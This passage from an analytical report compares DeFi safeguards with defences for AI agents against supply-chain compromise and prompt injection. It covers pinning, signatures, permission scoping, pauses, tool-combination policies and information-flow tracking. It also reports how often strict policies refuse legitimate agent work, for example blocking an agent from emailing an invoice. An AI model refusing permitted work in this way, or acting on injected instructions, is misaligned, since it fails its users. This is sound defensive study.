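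Urgent fixes are the main cost. A developer who waited a week to install the repaired version of Claude Code would have remained open to Plugin4Shell for that week. Waiting is worthwhile when

p_m × L_m > p_f × L_f

Here p_m is the probability that the release is malicious and somebody discovers this during the wait, and L_m is the loss from installing it. The term p_f is the probability that an attacker exploits a flaw that the release would have fixed, and L_f is the resulting loss. For a routine update, p_f is close to zero, so waiting makes sense. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, p_f may be far larger than p_m.

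Users can make an exception to the waiting period for new releases when a release fixes a security flaw, but an attacker can label a malicious version an urgent fix. It is safer to skip the wait only when a public advisory from someone other than the publisher names that exact version as the fix.

A waiting period also works for anything that users install, and it is easier to adopt there than in DeFi because a company can set its own for packages and skills. A DeFi user depends on the project to build in a timelock. Waiting does not work for hosted MCP servers, because their operators can change them at any moment.

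### Pinned versions

Basic smart contracts have version pinning built in, because nobody can edit their code once it is on the blockchain. Many developers now make their contracts upgradeable so they can fix mistakes. Beyer thinks this explains why problems with setup and upgrades rose from about 4% of audit findings in 2022 to about 11% by 2025.

Code that never changes also keeps its flaws. Truebit, a blockchain project, lost $26.4 million in the first half of 2026 because of an arithmetic error in an old contract. Pinning an agent's components to fixed versions has the same drawback, so somebody must keep reviewing new versions and updating the pins.

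The evidence for pinning is otherwise good. Pinning protected projects that had locked Trivy's add-on to its fingerprint, and it kept LiteLLM's official container image safe in March. The pin has to cover everything a component installs, and the agent has to check that the code it receives matches the pin. The products affected by Plugin4Shell did not make that check.

### What a signature proves

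Developers can sign a release with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record is a signed statement of which code repository and build process produced a package. Neither a release signature nor a provenance record proves that the code is safe, or even that its rightful owner wanted to release it.

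A flaw in npm that became public in October 2026 shows the difference. Under trusted publishing, the npm feature Cline had set up, a maintainer names the GitHub repository that may release a package. Zorz's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm recorded the repository's name but ignored the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that this worked only if the maintainer had never published the package from that repository.

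The security firm Bloom Security found the flaw and tested it on its own package. The resulting release carried a valid provenance record. The record correctly named the repository that built the package, but a stranger now owned that repository. A user who compared names might have seen nothing wrong.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, but does not know whether anyone used the flaw in an attack. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing an affected package, which shows that agents use such packages but not that this one was malicious. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, too many for a person to check one by one.

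Bloom told GitHub on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Permission to publish now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first release ties that permission to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it did the same for repositories that had already published.

Attackers have also released malicious packages with valid records by getting into the real publisher's systems. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how an intruder used a Red Hat maintainer's account on 1 June 2026 to publish more than 30 packages that stole credentials. The packages passed all of npm's trust checks. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September. LiteLLM's build system signed the malicious October release.

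Signatures are still worth checking. The March releases of LiteLLM did not come from the company's build system, so a user who required a provenance record from that system could have rejected them. Signatures limit where an attacker can publish from, but an attacker can still target the publisher's own systems.

Version pinning and code signing work for code that users install, as they do for ordinary software. They cannot prevent changes to a hosted server's behaviour or a web page's text, and an agent may act on either.

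### Several independent confirmations

DeFi projects often require several people or services to approve an action. Suppose each approver has a 1% chance of falling under an attacker's control and a 5% chance of being offline when needed, independently of the others.

| Approvals required | Chance that an attacker can forge approval | Chance that absences block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
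| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two out of three approvers to agree is safer and more reliable than relying on one. This advantage shrinks quickly if one break-in can reach several of them.

In DeFi, thieves took $624 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 after obtaining five of its nine keys, four of which belonged to one company. Three months later, thieves took $100 million from the Harmony bridge using two of its five keys. In the Bybit theft, the signers were different people, but they all relied on the same altered web page.

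A second verifier at Kelp's bridge would have stopped the theft if it had used other sources of blockchain data. If it had relied on the two corrupted servers, though, it could have signed the same false message. OpenZeppelin therefore passes on advice to use verifiers that different organisations control, compare data from several providers and treat any mismatch as a possible attack.

Agent developers can apply this to scanners. *Context Matters* compares the results of five on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of those had only a single flag. A registry that rejected every flagged skill would lose 31% of them, while one that waited for two scanners to agree would reject 8.7%:

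(8,402 − 6,032) / 27,111 ≈ 8.7%

The figures do not show which rule is better, because nobody has established which of these skills are malicious. Two scanners can agree because a skill is dangerous, or because both flag the same harmless phrase.

Asking several models is an even weaker safeguard when they all read the same material, because they can all repeat one source's mistake, as they did in the experiments with false search results.

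Independent confirmation transfers only in part to AI agents, because the confirmations have to come from sources that one attacker cannot easily reach. An agent about to pay an invoice gains little by having three models check whether the email looks genuine, since all three read what the attacker wrote. A better check is to compare the bank details with those the company recorded when it first hired the supplier, provided nobody can change that record by email.

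## Safeguards that limit the damage

Some bad components will get past every audit, scanner and signature check. The harm they do depends on the limits already in place and how quickly somebody reacts.

### Caps on loans and spending

A lender can limit its exposure to a token by lending less against each dollar of it or by accepting fewer tokens in total. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) compares how much different lenders offered against rsETH at the time of the Kelp theft. Aave's limit was 93% of the token's value, Fluid's about 75% and Spark's 72%. At Spark's limit, the $221 million of rsETH that the thief pledged at Aave would have supported loans of at most

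$221 million × 0.72 ≈ $159 million

instead of the $193 million the thief borrowed. A tight cap on the number of tokens could have saved more, but Aave had been loosening its caps. Nine days before the theft, it raised the cap in its main Ethereum market from 480,000 to 530,000 rsETH and the one on Mantle from 52,000 to 70,000. Lenders have a commercial reason to do this, since a cap can turn away paying customers on any day but prevents losses only in a crisis.

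Caps can also allow larger losses than they appear to. *Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) points out that a cap's effect depends on its currency, what it covers and when it resets. A cap counted in tokens allows a larger loss in dollars when the token's price rises, and a cap on one market does not stop a thief from using ten others. Bankr's default spending limit of $500 resets every day, so a thief who went unnoticed for 20 days could take $10,000.

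Spending limits suit agents that make payments, because the harm from theft is roughly proportional to the amount stolen. They do little to protect passwords or private documents, since a single message can leak the most valuable one.

### What separation costs

Separate markets can keep a bad token away from most depositors, although in the Stream case many of these markets had lent to the same borrower. They also tie up more capital, because cash held in one market cannot be lent in another. Chitra and colleagues illustrate this with an example of seven types of borrower and seven lending accounts. Each type may want to borrow up to $1 million, but together they never want more than $3 million. The lender also keeps a reserve large enough to cover everything one failed type could take.

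| Design | Money for lending | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: each type uses its own account | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| Fully shared: each type can use every account | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Partly shared: each type can use three accounts | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |

In the partly shared design, every account holds $0.5 million, so one failed borrower type can take at most $1.5 million. Any two types have only one account in common, which leaves enough money for the others. Under some assumptions about the cost of capital, the extra cost of full separation or full sharing grows in proportion to the number of types, while the extra cost of the best partly shared design grows only with the square root of that number.

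Chitra and colleagues estimate savings of up to 34.5% over designs like Aave's and Morpho's, but found smaller savings with grouped data from Morpho. Their reserve is also large enough only if one source of collateral fails at a time. Stream's and Elixir's tokens backed each other, so a lender would have had to count them as one source.

Giving an agent more tools lets it do more, but exposes more accounts to a single injected instruction. Developers can compromise by giving several agents a few tools each, provided those agents do not simply carry out one another's requests.

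### Narrow permissions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes several levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's authority. The developer can restrict which tools the agent sees and which recipients, files or amounts it can use them with. The developer can also limit how much of a tool's output reaches the model and how much authority the agent can hand to a helper. An agent that has to email a supplier's invoice to an accountant needs to read only that supplier's messages and send one message to one person.

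Local MCP servers usually run with the user's own rights, which gives them broad access. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) collected 21,097 servers and examined 4,806 more closely. Of those, 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though their categories were unrelated to files. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, should block this access, but only if its rules exclude the right files. The study confirmed 150 vulnerable cases under the sandbox rules it tested.

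The usual objection to narrow permissions is that they make an agent less useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack that a token limited to reading one code repository would have prevented. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which required write access, and the task after that might have needed another repository.

One safeguard is to set an agent's permissions for each task, since it cannot misuse a credential it never received. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody has time to reset them for every job. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the necessary permissions before the agent starts. The evaluation concludes that this is feasible. However, the program can misread an ambiguous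 request, and a manipulated request could obtain wider permissions than the user intended. The program should therefore work from the user's own words, not from emails or web pages the agent finds later. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how often such systems refuse legitimate requests or how much work they create for users.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The master key that let an intruder into LiteLLM's agent platform had been exposed for 136 days, so a 90-day expiry would have stopped the break-in. At Cline, only an expiry of less than about 20 days would have helped. No practical expiry is short enough to stop a program that uses a stolen token within a minute, as happened in the npm attacks.

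The evidence for narrow permissions is stronger than for any other limit on agents. At Cline, Smithery and LiteLLM, an agent or a credential had more authority than its job required.

### How fast DeFi pauses acted

Many DeFi contracts have an emergency pause, but early on people were slow to use it. *SoK*, a 2022 study of DeFi attacks, found that 87 of 183 attacked projects could pause. Of those, only 51 did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

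*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency measure such as a pause or freeze could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and people used such measures in 130 incidents. Elem and Talmon verified the details of 52 cases. Their "containment success" appears to measure the share of the money at risk that was saved or recovered.

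| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with the necessary keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| An appointed emergency body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Votes look best only because they did a different job. After thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million. A later vote authorised the return of the frozen money, and it could wait because the freeze had already secured the funds. The difference between keyholders and emergency bodies may also reflect the attacks each faced, and nine cases are too few to tell.

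These times probably make responses look faster than they are, because timing starts when somebody detects an attack rather than when it begins, and the sample includes only cases in which somebody acted. The times therefore cannot show how much faster DeFi has become at responding since 2022.

Individual cases suggest that a pause more often protects the next target than the first. In October 2024, attackers began a $50 million theft from the lender Radiant at 15:46 UTC, after compromising devices belonging to its signers. Radiant's council had paused its markets on several blockchains by 17:40. In May 2025, an attacker emptied one market at Cork, another DeFi project, which paused its remaining markets within about an hour. Kelp's pause came too late for the main theft but blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292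 million* (2026).

A narrow measure can disrupt fewer people than a full shutdown. In Elem and Talmon's sample, measures aimed at particular accounts or features saved 43.5% on average, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole project or blockchain. But a freeze can be too narrow. After the Balancer theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze suspected attacker addresses within two hours, yet the thieves still moved 78.5% of the money on Sonic because the freeze did not block every way of transferring it.

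A system can also slow down automatically. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes a bridge that tightens withdrawal limits when messages between blockchains arrive late. In a replay of 547 days of historical data, this reduced the worst shortfall by 73%. A forged message that arrived on time might not trigger the limits.

### Emergency powers as a weak point

Anyone who can stop or move other people's money is a target for thieves, and may also abuse the power. Arbitrum's council recovered ether from the Kelp thief by briefly changing a contract to move it without the thief's key. BlockSec points out that the council could use the same method on anyone's assets, and that only its own rules of conduct prevent this.

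Elem and Talmon weigh the benefits of such a power against its costs:

expected cost = S + Σ p_h × (T × D_h + B)

S is the cost of having the power, including the loss of users' trust. For each type of emergency h, p_h is its probability and D_h is the loss per hour until somebody stops it. T is the time it takes to stop the emergency, and B is the disruption from stopping it. Σ means adding up the costs for all types of emergency. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 million an hour. Reducing the response time from two hours to half an hour would save an average of 0.02 × 1.5 × $10 million, or $300,000 a year. The faster power is worth having only if it adds less than that to the other costs.

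The formula counts B once per pause, whatever the pause's length, on the grounds that a three-hour pause does about as much harm as a one-hour pause. That is hard to accept, because people who need their money lose more the longer they wait. Four days after the Kelp theft, five of six wrapped-ether markets at Aave were still frozen.

A project can reduce the danger by giving an emergency group the power to pause the service but not to move assets. A thief who steals the group's keys can then disrupt the service but not empty it. The power can also expire unless users renew it. StakeWise, a staking service, used emergency powers to recover $20.7 million after the Balancer theft, then began a vote to give up those powers. But an expiry date can leave a team unable to respond to a theft. Balancer's team could pause some of the affected pools, but its power to pause older ones had expired.

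### Who could pause an agent

A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. Reid and colleagues explain that when several companies' agents share a platform, no company can stop them all, and each has to rely on agreed rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole chain of agents. In the theft from Grok's wallet, neither xAI nor Bankr could have stopped both agents.

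Services can still stop a failure when no single switch shuts down the whole chain. Salesforce and Salesloft cut off the Drift thieves by cancelling tokens, and PyPI stopped new downloads of LiteLLM's malicious releases. None of them had to control the victims' agents. Services that hold money, data or packages are therefore the most practical places to stop a failure that crosses companies.

DeFi projects can call Security Alliance's emergency hotline, which operates under an agreement that legally protects people who help in good faith. Agent developers could set up a similar hotline for warnings, but a false report could cut off an honest company. A short suspension that ends unless someone confirms the problem would limit that harm.

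### Half-finished work

An agent that stops halfway through booking a trip may have paid for the flight but not booked the hotel. If it starts again, it may pay for the flight twice. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each action and holding back irreversible ones until the related work is complete. If the work fails, the system discards the held actions and tries to undo the others.

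Undoing changes to files can be quick. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend an email, and that undoing one agent's work is difficult when other agents were working at the same time. Delaying the email does not help if the agent needs a reply to continue. Few researchers have addressed these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to undo actions in only 27 of 435 works.

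*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that continues a task after an agent fails, keeping the completed steps and replacing the remaining ones. The failed agent can only choose a reason from a fixed list, so it cannot slip instructions into its report. With two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks in the researchers' own test set, compared with 35.0% and 47.8% for a system without such defences. It completed only about 65% of ordinary tasks, though this was more than a rival defence completed. It also needs a trusted coordinator, which agents on the open internet do not have.

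Pausing agents works best when one organisation controls the task or a shared service can cut off access. Developers should decide in advance which actions an agent should finish, undo or hold when it is paused.

### Rules for combinations of tools

Two tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. The paper proposes a system that checks the whole set of tools before an agent starts work.

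DeFi has begun to use a related method. Under Phylax's Credible Layer, developers specify conditions that must never occur, and the operator of a blockchain simulates each transaction and rejects any that would cause one. The Linea network added it in January 2026. There is no loss record yet to judge it by, and it protects only against the conditions developers have listed. It also requires simulating the result of an action, which an agent's operator cannot do for an email to a person.

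Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft give every tool a policy with six parts. In their example, an agent has one tool that reads internal files and another that sends requests to websites.

| Part of the policy | File reader | Web client | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | Controls on access and data flow | Controls on network boundaries and transmission | The strictest setting for each control |
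| Most sensitive data it handles | Confidential | Public | Confidential |
| Ban on sending its data outside | No | No | No |
| Direction in which data can move | Internal only | Outbound | Includes outbound |
| Networks where it can run | Its own list | Its own list | Only networks on both lists |
| Longest session | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |

Neither tool explicitly bans sending data outside, but the system blocks the combination because it includes both confidential data and a tool that can send data out. Adding another tool can make the combined policy stricter but never looser.

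The system has to check all the tools together because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If one tool can run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C, each pair has a network in common, but no network works for all three.

In the system's default mode, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. A looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that can send it outside. The researchers tested both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools covered by 16 policies. Of those tools, 22 were modelled on a coding agent's.

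| Combinations tested | Refused in default mode | Refused in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 groups of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| 992 ordered pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| 4,960 groups of three tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These figures are shares of all possible combinations, not of attacks prevented or useful tasks lost. No agent attempted a task in this test, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers classified the tools.

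Their catalogue gives some idea of the useful tasks these policies would block, though. The email policy conflicts with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent could not read an invoice from a file and email it to an accountant. In the default mode, a coding agent could not read files and run commands in the same session. The looser mode allows that, but neither mode lets the agent read files and search the web.

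A second phase checks the sensitivity of each file or record as the agent opens it. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and then salary data, and the system ends the session when the agent tries to upload a file. The demonstration of this phase covered only three scenarios. The second phase also cannot reverse the first phase's refusal of a harmless task, and ending a session can leave work unfinished.

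Someone must also write a policy for every tool and update it when the tool changes. Schneider and colleagues want developers to write these policies. Developers have a reason to make them too permissive, so under the proposal a central security team would set minimum standards. Schneider and colleagues accept that the system will refuse some legitimate work, arguing that people can notice and correct a bad refusal but cannot undo a leak. That is reasonable for salary records or medical files, but in everyday work frequent refusals could lead users to turn the system off.

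A policy also cannot guarantee that a stranger's tool has no hidden behavior. The unofficial Postmark server had to send email, so a policy that allowed this would not have revealed that it also sent copies to someone else. A sandbox that restricted where the server could connect might have stopped the copying.

### Tracking where data came from

A system can allow more combinations if it knows which data each action uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

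Before a tool call with serious consequences, FIDES checks that untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it. It can also check that everyone who will receive data is allowed to read it. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores untrusted results in sealed containers that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can open a container and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date. This way, an agent could find the latest invoice and forward it without exposing the main model to instructions hidden in the text.

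With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the rules in force, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its guarantee assumes that the tools are trustworthy, so it would not cover the Postmark server either.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this kind can reduce task completion by up to 30%. It argues that the comparison is unfair because undefended agents often have to ask a person before acting. The paper's own design tells the agent the rules in advance and lets it ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. This design cut the number of requests by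 a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, but one careless approval could let through every instruction in the email.

FIDES-style tracking can also miss connections. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested it on 400 scenarios that included indirect and delayed influences. The tracking scored 0.522, where 1 means no missed connections and no false alarms, while the researchers' own program scored 0.928. However, the researchers built the test around the weaknesses their program addresses. Their program also examines records afterwards, so it does not block anything.

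Restrictive labels can also spread until they block useful work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents on tasks with 20 tool calls. When four of the calls involved sensitive data, sending messages through a central coordinator instead of directly between agents increased the share of calls under a sensitive label by about five percentage points, because the coordinator picked up labels from everything it passed on.

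Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents with direct links. But linking every agent to every other takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and somebody has to monitor them all. No arrangement fully prevented the spread, so people or programs would sometimes have to remove labels, and each removal could be a mistake.

Data tracking is still more promising for everyday agents than refusing whole combinations of tools, because it can let an agent send a public document but block a private one. Companies could start by using it for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to outsiders, where an unnecessary request for approval does much less harm than a mistake.

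### Reserves, freezes and insurance

A reserve can repay victims even if nobody catches the thief, but it has to be large enough and cover the loss that occurs. Aave's wrapped-ether reserve covered only one market and was smaller than the lowest estimate of Aave's losses from the Kelp theft. Aave also had a treasury worth $181 million, but $54 million of that was in its own token, whose price could fall in the same crisis.

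Freezes can recover money that a reserve would otherwise have to replace. According to BlockSec, about 31% of the Kelp thief's proceeds had been frozen or intercepted by 22 April. Another 23% sat untouched at one address, and the thief had spread or was spreading the remaining 46% across many others. If an agent loses money, a bank or blockchain may also be able to freeze it.

Contracts could settle in advance who pays when an agent fails. A company that buys an agent can ask its supplier to accept responsibility for the tools it includes. It is much harder to get the same commitment from the author of a free MCP server, who may be anonymous or have no money. Making suppliers liable for the servers they choose would give them a reason to check their tools and limit the tools' permissions, but also a reason to offer fewer tools. A supplier also cannot reasonably answer for every server a customer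 adds on its own.

Insurance can cover losses that no supplier is able to pay, but shared components make it difficult. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects to pay $1 million:

1,000 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $1 million

Consider an insurer that expects to pay an average of $1 million a year for its customers' losses. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have to pay more than $2 million in a year. If they all come from one library with a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. An insurer that checked each customer separately could miss that they all depend on the same library.

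Insurance can cover lost money and also pay for investigating a leak and replacing stolen credentials. Insurers would need to know what happened in each case, which is hard when agents' records are private. A payment mandate registered in advance would at least let them check whether a payment broke the rules. Cover may make customers less careful, but insurers can partly offset this by charging less to customers who use narrow permissions and short-lived credentials.
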